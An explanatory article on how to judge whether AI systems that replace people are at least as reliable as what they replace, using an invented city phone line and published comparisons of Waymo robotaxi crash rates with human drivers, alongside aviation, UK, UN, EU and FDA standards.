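# Reliability and robustness requirements for AI systems that replace people or older systems

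## What the requirement says and the terms it needs

AI systems now drive taxis, read mammograms, forecast the weather and answer phones, work previously done by people or older machines. Those who hand over such work commonly require the new system to be at least as reliable as what it replaces. This requirement is harder to apply than to state, because somebody has to decide what counts as a failure, whose record to use and how much testing is enough. The *incumbent* is the people or older system whose work the AI takes over. The *comparator* is the stated version of the incumbent used as the yardstick, such as the average driver or, as in the UN's rules for automated driving, a careful and competent one.

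*Measuring Reliability* gives one written version of the condition. It is part of the AI Knowledge Tree, a set of online cards on military AI ethics that the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the UK Ministry of Defence's research arm, helped to make. The card says that where AI systems actually replace people or established ways of working, they must, "at a minimum, perform as reliably as" their predecessors. It adds that combat may call for a much higher standard than training. The rule sets no standard for AI that does something nobody did before.

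The card is a discussion aid, and its disclaimer says that it does not replace the ministry's formal processes. The ministry's own texts set weaker requirements. The fifth principle in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) is that AI-enabled systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". It calls for "suitably" reliable systems that perform within acceptable limits, but does not compare them with an incumbent. That comparison appears in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936. Where AI complements or replaces an existing approach, whether software, human judgement or a mixture, teams must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, showing that the AI is "Globally At Least Equivalent" to them "may be appropriate". The card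 therefore requires equivalence where the directive only offers it as an option.

A second difference is that JSP 936 refers to the incumbent's *targets*, while the card refers to how reliably the incumbent actually performs. An AI system can match staff who have missed their target for years and still miss it, or meet the target and still be less reliable than staff who beat it every month. Part 2 of JSP 936 might show how the ministry has handled this in practice, since it holds the library of earlier projects that the card recommends as precedent, but it is not available to the general public, according to the AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936* card.

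### An invented phone line

Suppose a city runs a 24-hour information line where staff transfer callers to the right office. The example and its figures are invented.

| What the city counts | Staff's record | Over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | | 600,000 |
| Misrouted calls | 2% of calls | 12,000 |
| Dangerously misrouted calls | 1 in 10,000 calls | 60 |
| Time when the line is down | 0.1% (open 99.9%) | about 8¾ hours |

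About one in 200 misrouted calls is dangerous, for example when a caller who smells gas ends up in the queue for parking permits. The city now wants an AI system to take over from the staff, provided it is at least as reliable as they are. The system could match the staff on some of the three records in the table and not on others, and the condition leaves open whether a better score on one makes up for a worse score on another.

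### Five properties that can come apart

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, gives the standard definition of reliability. A reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. The interval can be a length of time, a distance or a number of operating cycles, provided the unit is clear.

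The definition does not say whether a wrong answer is a failure. The US standards institute NIST uses the same wording, and its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) treats reliability as a goal for the "overall correctness" of a system's operation. ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), a working outline for a possible standard, is narrower. It says that assessing reliability means estimating failure-free running and does not determine whether an output is factually correct. The outline is not fully consistent on this, since it classes a scheduling agent's overlapping or otherwise incorrect meeting proposals as a reliability failure. The narrow reading is of little use for a system that replaces people, because a city would not keep a clerk who never missed a shift but sent callers to the wrong office. Reliability here therefore means performing the intended function consistently,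 over a stated period and under stated conditions, and the intended function of the phone line is to get callers to the right place.

*Consistency* means giving the same or an equivalent result each time a task is repeated, even if that result is wrong. A phone system that sends every question about parking permits to the tax office is consistent, though it doesn't help callers who want a permit. Similarly, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores outcome consistency so that an agent that fails the same task on every attempt gets full marks.

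*Robustness* is keeping acceptable performance when inputs or conditions differ from those expected. The AI Knowledge Tree's *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development* uses reliability for work within defined operating limits and robustness for inputs and situations outside them. A phone system could match the staff for months of ordinary traffic, then fail in a storm, when the lines crackle and people ask about things nobody planned for. It would be reliable under its stated conditions but not robust. A system that routes 85% of calls correctly on both clear and terrible lines is robust but much less reliable than the staff, who route 98% correctly on both.

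The sources differ on how much robustness requires. ISO/IEC's vocabulary defines it as maintaining a level of performance under varied circumstances. JSP 936 requires only that the system "respond appropriately" to inputs outside its intended design, and passing a call it can't understand to a person would seem to qualify. The JSP 936 definition is more realistic for a system that takes over a job, provided a person is still available to take the call.

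*Availability* is the share of time in which people can use the service when they need it. A system might route 99.9% of its calls correctly but be offline every Monday morning. A system might also be online but give wrong answers, like the New York City government chatbot that, as Rabanser and colleagues recount, gave businesses illegal advice. The software-quality standard *ISO 25010* lists availability as one part of reliability. For a replacement system, it is more practical to treat them separately, because the city measures misrouting per call and downtime in hours, and the two problems have mostly different remedies.

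That standard also defines scalability, as the degree to which a product can handle growing or shrinking workloads. A replacement needs a slightly fuller definition, in which *scalability* means maintaining reliability and availability as the number of users, tasks or machines grows. A system may work well in a pilot with a hundred calls a day but leave callers waiting at the full load of about 1,640. Another may take any number of calls at once but misroute a tenth of them at every volume, so the city should not buy it even though it scales well.

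### Why average accuracy is not reliability

Vendors and researchers usually report the share of test tasks that a system got right. Rabanser and colleagues object that this figure doesn't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Suppose two candidates for the invented phone line are both 98% accurate. One misroutes every call about school meals, which make up 2% of the traffic. The other misroutes one call in fifty with no pattern. Once somebody notices the school-meals fault, the city can fix it by sending those calls to a person. Until then, parents who call about school meals are misrouted every time. Random errors affect callers more evenly, but the city can't fix them by redirecting one type of call.

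Average accuracy also doesn't reflect how severe the errors are. If the system makes the same 12,000 errors a year as the staff, but 600 of its errors are dangerous compared with 60 of theirs, its accuracy is still 98%.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that average accuracy measures capability, and that a claim about reliability also needs a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope and documented evidence. This position comes from older branches of engineering, not from experiments, but it is hard to see how one could test a claim that lacked any of the three.

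Their definition of failure covers wrong outcomes and unacceptable ways of reaching right ones, such as privacy breaches and unauthorised actions. A correct answer based on invalid reasoning counts as a reasoning failure, while a system that detects it lacks grounds for an answer and passes the case to a person has behaved reliably. Both rules need care when comparing the system with staff. Nobody audits the reasoning of a clerk who guesses the right office for a caller, so the city should count lucky guesses against both the system and the staff, or against neither. A system that transferred every call to a person would have no failures under the second rule, so the city would need to cap the share of calls the system may transfer, or at least report that share beside the error rate.

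The operating envelope, or *operating conditions*, covers the circumstances in which the system is meant to work: its users, the mix of inputs, the other software it depends on, and the changes and attacks its owners expect. Engineers of automated vehicles call this the operational design domain, and JSP 936 borrows the term. The ministry says that AI can't be expected to be reliable outside that domain, and that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour even inside it. Setting a boundary does allow a better estimate of the risk within it. A figure such as "misroutes 2% of calls" means little without knowing whether it includes callers with poor English or calls on the night of a flood.

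Evidence comes from tests before the handover and monitoring after it, and it can go out of date. Pan and colleagues hold that measured results support a claim only for the exact configuration tested, so a changed prompt, model or tool calls for retesting whatever the change affects. In a sample case from ISO/IEC's working outline, a product relies on a commercial language model and always uses the latest version, because newer versions have done better at the product's task. Some past updates changed the form of the model's output, and the product failed until its developers rewrote the prompts. The product had become less reliable even though the model had become more capable. JSP 936 ties the required confidence to the risk that a failure would bring. By that standard, the city needs stronger evidence for gas leaks than for parking permits.

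### Failures divided by exposure

A count of failures becomes a rate only when someone divides it by *exposure*, the amount of use over which the failures occurred:

failure rate = number of failures ÷ exposure

For the invented line's staff, the rate is 12,000 ÷ 600,000, or 0.02 misroutings per call. Leaving out the division can reverse a comparison. Pan and colleagues use records from companies testing self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019, and count "disengagements", when a car left autonomous mode. Waymo had 224 disengagements, almost four times Zoox's 58, but its cars had driven far more. Per 1,000 miles, Zoox had 0.593 disengagements, about seven times Waymo's 0.083. The usefulness of the rate still depends on how failure is defined. A disengagement is not a crash, and dangerous driving is not counted if nobody takes over.

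The same gap limits what can be learned from reports of single incidents. The New York chatbot's advice proves that such failures occur. Judging whether the chatbot did worse than the officials who used to answer these questions would require the number of questions it answered and a similar record for the officials.

The unit of exposure is also a choice, and it can be picked to make a service look better. Suppose every misrouted caller rings back, with the same chance of being misrouted again. If 2% of calls are misrouted, there are about 2.04 misroutings for every hundred people with a question, a negligible difference. If 20% of calls are misrouted, there are 25. The rate per call is lower than the rate per person, and the gap widens as the service gets worse.

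### The order of the work

For the phone line, the city would start with the comparator, deciding which staff and which calls to compare the AI with and measuring the staff's record properly. It can then set the target, which may be to match the staff's 2%, beat it, or meet a fixed limit on dangerous calls regardless of how the staff perform. Design follows, because the target and the operating conditions together determine what the system must do when a call falls outside those conditions. The city then gathers evidence. How many calls this takes depends on the target, since an event that happens once in 10,000 calls takes far more calls to measure than one that happens once in 50. After the handover, operation mostly means keeping the line open. Growth from a pilot to the full 600,000 calls comes next. Monitoring starts with the first live call and continues for as long as the system is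 in use, because the callers, the city's offices and the model will all change.

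## Choosing the comparator and measuring its record

Clerks on the same phone line differ in how well they route calls, and drivers in the same city differ in how often they crash. A requirement that an AI system be as reliable as "the staff" or "human drivers" must therefore specify which clerks or drivers to compare it with. The choice matters most when a few people cause much of the harm.

Suppose the invented phone line has 20 clerks, each taking 30,000 calls a year. Eighteen misroute 1% of their calls and two misroute 11%. Together they misroute 12,000 calls a year, which is the mean error rate of 2% in the city's records. The two weakest clerks misroute 6,600 of those calls, while the median clerk misroutes only 1% of their own. An AI system with an error rate of 1.5% would beat the mean but do worse than 18 of the 20 clerks.

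| What the city does | Misrouted calls a year |
|---|---|
| Keeps all 20 clerks as they are | 12,000 |
| Gives every call to the AI | 9,000 |
| Gives the AI only the calls of the 18 better clerks | 14,700 |
| Trains the two weaker clerks up to the level of the rest | 6,000 |

If the AI takes every call, the clerks' mean is the right comparator, because it determines how many calls are misrouted. The robotaxi company Waymo gives a similar reason for comparing its cars with all human drivers in the area, saying the result shows how the technology affects the status quo. The median describes the typical clerk, so an AI that falls short of it will look worse than most of the people it replaces. That may affect whether staff accept the AI, but not how many calls are misrouted.

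The mean of the whole staff is misleading when the AI replaces only some of them. For example, the two weaker clerks might work nights, while the AI takes over the day shift. Douglas_Knight made this point about driving in a comment on alyssavance's forum post *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022). Robotaxis first replace taxi drivers, who are probably sober, so the mean taxi driver is the standard they have to beat. Cheap robotaxis might later also replace trips by drunk or tired drivers. Waymo would find the comparison with taxi drivers hard to make, since it knows of no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers that cover both miles and a wide range of crashes.

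Another option is to compare the system with a careful and competent practitioner, which is the UN's standard for automated driving. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that a benchmark based on the average driver includes the worst drivers. Waymo also tests its software against a model of a driver who is unimpaired and has their eyes on the conflict. Nobody records how many miles people drive in that state, so Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for it and can only compare how the model driver and the software handle particular situations. The city's comparison is easier, because it can ask its best clerks where they would have sent a set of recorded calls.

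A buyer should also compare the AI with the best available alternative. In the table, training two clerks prevents twice as many misroutings as buying the AI. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes a similar argument for public transport, citing transport researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. This comparator's weakness is that the alternative may never happen. Training might fail, and rejecting robotaxis won't give a city a bus network if it lacks one.

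People who already use software are a more concrete alternative. A clerk with a good search tool may misroute far fewer calls than one with a printed directory, and the tool may cost less than an AI that replaces the clerk. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that made this comparison for driving. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Against people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which typically have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the stricter comparator hardly changed the result.

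For the phone line, the main comparator should be the staff's average performance on the calls the AI will take. Before spending the money, the city should also compare the AI with retrained or better-equipped staff.

### Putting both records on the same terms

The city should compare the AI and the staff on the same task, with the same mix of calls, at the same hours and times of year. An AI that handles the easy calls and passes the difficult ones to a person will have a lower error rate than the staff even if it is no better at any kind of call.

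The system and its comparator also need the same definition of failure, including the unit counted. Waymo illustrates this with US police records for 2022, which contain 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. If it were compared with the 1.9, a fleet exactly as good as human drivers would appear to crash about three-quarters more often.

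The reporting threshold is harder to match. People in the United States don't report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, partly to keep their insurance premiums down. Until the rules changed in 2025, robotaxi companies had to report almost everything, including a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Analysts can add an estimate of the unreported human crashes, or remove the machine's crashes that a person would not have reported. They can also count only events that are hard to hide. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes a Waymo analysis that did this with airbag crashes and found 13 in 44 million miles, compared with an estimated 78 for human drivers. But such events are rare, so the comparison rests on small numbers.

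### The insurance institute's study of Waymo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, removed minor crashes from the count for automated cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 records that companies had filed with the federal road-safety regulator between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers dropped about a quarter of these because the car was off public roads, a person was driving, or the incident didn't count as a crash. They dropped two more that had no usable description, which left 736 crashes with the automation engaged.

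The three researchers then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company's name on the car. The answer was yes if an airbag had gone off, and probably no if somebody had complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't. They counted both the 80 crashes they marked "yes" and the 79 they marked "maybe", which together made up 22% of the 736. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these crashes, 64 of them with no human driver.

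Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities and years, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49.

| City | Waymo's driverless crashes | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Waymo's difference |
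|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result is no evidence against Waymo. At the human rate, its cars would have had 1.9 crashes there, and they had two. (The paper rounds the difference to 3%; the institute's news release gives 4%.) Waymo's mix of cities does little to improve its overall figure, although over half its miles were in Phoenix, where human drivers crash most. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives about 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

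The judgement about reporting affects the result far more. Of the 736 crashes, 372 involved driverless Waymo cars. Counting all 372 gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 that the researchers were confident about gives 0.5, or 88% below it. The unfiltered comparison is unfair, but it shows how much the result depends on three people's reading of short and often partly redacted descriptions.

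Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the records, which they found in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" ones and 16% of the rest. That order gives some support to their judgements. Applying the percentages to all 736 crashes gives about 180 with some police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they kept. These figures don't really support their inference that the count may be too high, which would make the result conservative. Nor do they prove that the count is too low, because police may be more likely to attend a robotaxi crash than an ordinary one.

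### What the study leaves uncorrected

Some of the remaining differences probably favour Waymo. Arizona's threshold for police-reported damage was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the human record in Phoenix may include smaller crashes. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so they had no occupants who could be injured. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, have fallen by a similar amount. That is a good argument against empty cars explaining most of the reduction, though they must explain some of it.

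The San Francisco comparison probably errs in the other direction. Waymo drove roughly within the city, while the human figures cover a wider urban area that includes Oakland. If the city's streets are harder to drive than those in the wider area, the 35% figure understates Waymo's advantage there. Almost half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Without mileage by speed limit, nobody can tell how this second mismatch affects the crash rates.

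The 81% figure excludes seven Waymo crashes that may have caused injuries of unknown severity. Waymo's rate would still be about 72% lower than the human rate if all seven were counted as injury crashes and none of the equivalent human cases were. Results by type of crash are less certain. Waymo's rate of collisions with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this is based on three crashes, and companies had to report even trivial contact with a cyclist.

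The human record also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that they compared Waymo with how people actually drive rather than how well a person could drive, and that a lower crash rate doesn't by itself make a robotaxi safe.

The researchers could not assess any other company. The same filtering left 50 crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi service, and 10 involving Zoox, but neither company published the mileage needed to calculate a rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. The researchers want the regulator to require mileage by month and location, and Waymo supports better reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). A city considering another operator can't use the 68% figure to judge that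 operator, because it covers only Waymo in four cities up to the end of 2024.

### Waymo's own benchmark

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

Waymo adjusts the human crash count, whereas the institute reduced Waymo's. It takes police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding those on freeways. It then weights the human rate by where its own cars drive, because crashes are more common in dense districts. It also corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, a figure based on police and insurance data and a national phone survey.

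If 32% of crashes are missing, the recorded number has to be divided by 0.68, which raises the human rate by almost half. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's 0.67 would still be about 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which if anything favours the human drivers.

The overall reductions in injury crashes, 81% and 82%, are close for such different methods. Waymo reports rates about two and a half times the institute's for both Waymo cars and human drivers, so the ratio stays nearly the same. The agreement does not hold within San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the institute's is 1.27. Under-reporting explains less than a third of that gap. Most of the rest probably comes from weighting Waymo's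 benchmark towards the busiest districts, although the periods differ too. Waymo publishes the crash counts and mileage by location, so outsiders can check the weighting, and the gap is large enough to justify doing so.

How much safer a system appears also depends on which failures are counted. Axios quotes Waymo's claim to be "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". This is true of serious-injury crashes, of which Waymo had about three, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. The factor is between five and six for injuries of any kind, and about three for the institute's police-reportable crashes.

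### Objections to the comparison

Some critics doubt that the data support any conclusion. A Bloomberg article by Zipper acknowledged Waymo's roughly tenfold advantage on serious injuries but suggested that the figures could mislead. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that robotaxis put people in harm's way 80% to 90% less often on a wide range of measures. It objects that critics dwell on dangerous things that robotaxis do and people wouldn't, without asking how often the reverse happens. On collisions, the reply is the stronger argument, particularly now that the institute has reached a similar result by a different method, though both results rely on Waymo's self-reported mileage.

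The evidence on deaths is weaker. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, its message was that it was already saving lives. Koopman objected to this in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*. He estimated that at that rate Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average US driver. Its mileage has since grown greatly, but the 170.7 million miles it had reached by December 2025 were still too few for it to report deaths separately.

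Streetsblog USA instead criticizes the institute for counting only collisions. Robotaxis have also parked in bike lanes, passed school buses, blocked emergency vehicles and, according to Smart Cities Dive, driven into flooded streets. Waymo's figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi that has stopped in the road, but an ambulance that arrives late because of a stalled robotaxi appears in neither record. Human drivers block ambulances too, and nobody has counted how often, so this gap in the evidence doesn't count against either side.

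A crash rate per mile also doesn't show how much traffic a service adds. Streetsblog USA cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Waymo answers that it would have to increase total mileage by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. Whether the service increases crashes depends on what its rides replace. At Waymo's injury rate, it takes more than five robotaxi miles to produce as many injury crashes as one human-driven mile, so replacing car trips is safer even with a lot of empty driving. But a ride that replaces a bus trip adds a car to the road, because the bus would have run anyway.

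Better data would not remove one objection to the statistical case for robotaxis, which the security technologist Schneier relays in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. A drug company whose trial harms people can't excuse itself by pointing out that the patients would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both the objection and the statistical case compelling.

### When nobody recorded the errors

Most jobs have no equivalent of police crash reports. Suppose the city had never measured its staff's 2% misrouting rate and had only a complaint log, which showed 3,000 misrouted calls a year, or 0.5%. The log would miss most errors because most callers who reach the wrong office ring again instead of complaining. If the city then checked every transfer made by an AI and found that it misrouted 1%, the AI would appear to misroute calls twice as often as the staff, although its true error rate was half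 theirs.

The remedy is to recheck a sample of past work. The city keeps recordings, so from the past year's calls it randomly draws 500 from callers with limited English, who make 5% of calls, and 1,500 from everyone else. A simple random sample of 2,000 would contain only about 100 callers with limited English, too few to learn much about them. Two reviewers listen to each call separately, without hearing where the clerk sent it, and write down the right office. A third settles disagreements, much as the institute's researchers required two of three to agree. The city then compares the reviewers' answers with the clerks' transfers.

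| Callers | Share of all calls | Calls checked | Misrouted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With limited English | 5% | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| Everyone else | 95% | 1,500 | 27 | 1.8% |

Simply adding up the errors gives 57 in 2,000, or 2.85%. This is too high, because the city deliberately picked extra calls from the group with more errors. Each group has to count according to its share of all calls:

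overall error rate = (0.05 × 6%) + (0.95 × 1.8%) ≈ 2%

The staff therefore misroute about 12,000 calls a year, four times the number in the complaint log. The separate rates are worth keeping because an AI that misrouted 12% of callers with limited English and just under 1.5% of the others would match the staff overall while doubling the errors for the callers who already had the worst service.

Reviewers also make mistakes. A single reviewer who wrongly marked 1% of correct transfers as errors would add about 19 false errors to the 57 real ones. A second reviewer catches most of these, except when a call is so ambiguous that both reviewers misjudge it. The city can label such calls "unclear" and report the error rate with and without them.

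This sample is too small to measure dangerous misroutings. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 calls, a random sample of 2,000 would contain none about 82% of the time. The city should instead search its transcripts for words such as "gas", "smoke" and "chest pain". Suppose the search finds 6,000 calls a year, and reviewers find 27 dangerous misroutings in a random half of them. That suggests at least 54 a year, since the search would miss a caller who mentions "a funny smell". The gas company and the ambulance service may be able to supply some of the missing cases from their records of people who had called the city first.

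When the AI's transfers are ready to check, the same reviewers should judge them by the same rules, mixed in with the clerks' so that nobody knows which is which.

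## Setting the target: match, exceed or meet an absolute limit

Once the city knows that its staff misroute 2% of calls, it has to decide how good the AI must be. It could require the AI to match the staff, to beat them, or to stay under a limit set independently of their performance. Safety law also has a rule with no set figure, which requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

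### Targets relative to the incumbent

The French railway rule GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good") requires a new rail system to carry no more overall risk than an equivalent existing one. The UK Ministry of Defence has an option for AI with almost the same wording, "Globally At Least Equivalent". Carmakers have proposed a slightly stricter target in an industry paper published by BMW Group. Automated vehicles should achieve a "positive risk balance" compared with average human driving, which means that they must prevent more harm than they add.

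The word "globally" allows a new system to be worse in some respects if it is better in others, so somebody has to decide how much each respect counts. Suppose the AI on the invented phone line misroutes 9,000 calls a year instead of 12,000, but 90 of its errors are dangerous instead of 60. It avoids 3,030 ordinary misroutings and adds 30 dangerous ones, so it passes only if the city treats a dangerous misrouting as less than 101 times as bad as an ordinary one. A contract that requires only "overall equivalence" leaves the assessor to choose that number.

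A relative target works when the people or system being replaced have a well-measured record that people accept. If staff had misrouted 20% of calls for years, an AI system that matched them would only preserve a bad service.

### Fixed limits

Aviation has the best-known fixed limit. Regulators require a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. The limit applies to each way in which the systems could fail catastrophically, not to the whole aircraft. Regulators derived it from the record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed about a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems and assumed that a design had about a hundred potentially catastrophic failures:

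(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The figure therefore began as a relative target, under which the systems in new airliners should not cause serious accidents more often than those in old ones.

Nobody can test for such a rate directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If three independent computers each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The calculation doesn't work for three copies of one AI model, because they tend to make the same errors on the same inputs. A buyer who copies aviation's target into a contract for an AI system is probably asking for something no vendor can demonstrate.

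Fixed limits suit jobs with no incumbent, and harms too severe to excuse on the grounds that staff also caused them. Their main weakness is that they can block an improvement. If the city allowed at most one dangerous misrouting in 100,000 calls, it would reject an AI that makes one in 30,000 and keep staff who make one in 10,000. The result would be 40 more dangerous misroutings a year than with the AI.

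### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

British health and safety law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may stop adding precautions only when the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose the city's AI would make the same 60 dangerous misroutings a year as the staff. The city's keyword search for urgent calls, run on live transcripts, flags 6,000 calls a year, and a person needs three minutes to check each one, or 300 hours in total. If these checks prevent 40 of the 60 misroutings, they take 7.5 hours of work per misrouting prevented, and the city would struggle to justify not doing them. Checking all 600,000 calls would take 30,000 hours and prevent at most 20 more misroutings, at nearly 1,500 extra hours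 each. It would also catch ordinary errors, but the city could reasonably decide not to check every call.

The rule is most useful once a system has met its other targets, because it leads to cheap improvements that a pass mark would not require. On its own, it could allow a dangerous system whose faults are expensive to fix. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, therefore also sets upper limits on risk. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing it.

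### What the law requires

The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It adopted them as two regulations. Global Technical Regulation 26 is under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, and Regulation 185 is under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The January draft's two central requirements were that a system pose no unreasonable risk and that it drive "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

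The draft global regulation also requires that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", but it sets no numerical limits, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out. Read literally, the collision rule sets a fixed limit of zero, and no finite amount of testing could prove that a system meets it. The manufacturer has to show safety mainly through a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the drafters relied more on safety cases, audited management and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

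Manufacturers also get some choice of comparator. Under a proposed change to the rules' guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they would explain how they define the competent and careful driver, and the guidance would not presume that any one approach is better. Two manufacturers could then meet the same rule even if one used a stricter comparator. The guidance won't be final before March 2027.

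An older UN rule for automated lane-keeping, Regulation 157, combines numerical limits with a comparison to a human driver. In the copy on Lexploria, a car travelling at 60 km/h must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front. Where the rule gives no figure, the car must limit risk "at least to the level at which a competent and careful human driver" could. This is a better model for a buyer because an inspector can measure the distance, and the human comparison covers situations the rule doesn't list.

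The new rules don't yet bind manufacturers directly. Each country has to decide how to put the global regulation into its own law, and Sidley's lawyers note that US law doesn't change automatically. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected start date about a month after the vote, but the formal notice on Regulation 185 from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, Regulation 185 will take effect around the end of January 2027.

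Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for two relative targets, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The first is for authorised vehicles to have a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent ...". The second is for Britain's roads to be safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. This second target matters because robotaxis that drove as well as careful people could still add crashes if they mainly replaced bus trips.

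According to the Department for Transport's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the draft principles describe the careful driver by behaviour such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the final statement to go to Parliament in 2027.

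The EU's AI Act sets its target for high-risk systems without reference to human performance. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which is an effort-based rule. Providers must state the systems' accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A system could therefore outperform the staff it replaces and still fall short if better products exist.

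These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The Act's list of high-risk uses includes classifying emergency calls, so an EU city with a phone line like the one in the invented example would need advice on whether its gas-leak calls bring it within the rules.

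Under section 513(i) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can get a medical device cleared if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Both devices must have the same intended use, and if the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is "as safe and effective as a legally marketed device" and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. An AI that takes over a doctor's judgement for the first time may have no earlier device to match. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration used a separate route for new kinds of device to authorise IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. Later products could then use IDx-DR as their comparator.

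### Is human level the right bar?

Some critics think human-level safety is too low a target because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A stronger argument is that Waymo's cars have had about 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so a rival could crash at about five times Waymo's rate and still match the human average. A regulator has little reason to accept that where a safer service is already available. The rival could fairly reply that it serves towns where Waymo doesn't operate and the alternative is still a human driver, but that reply weakens as Waymo expands.

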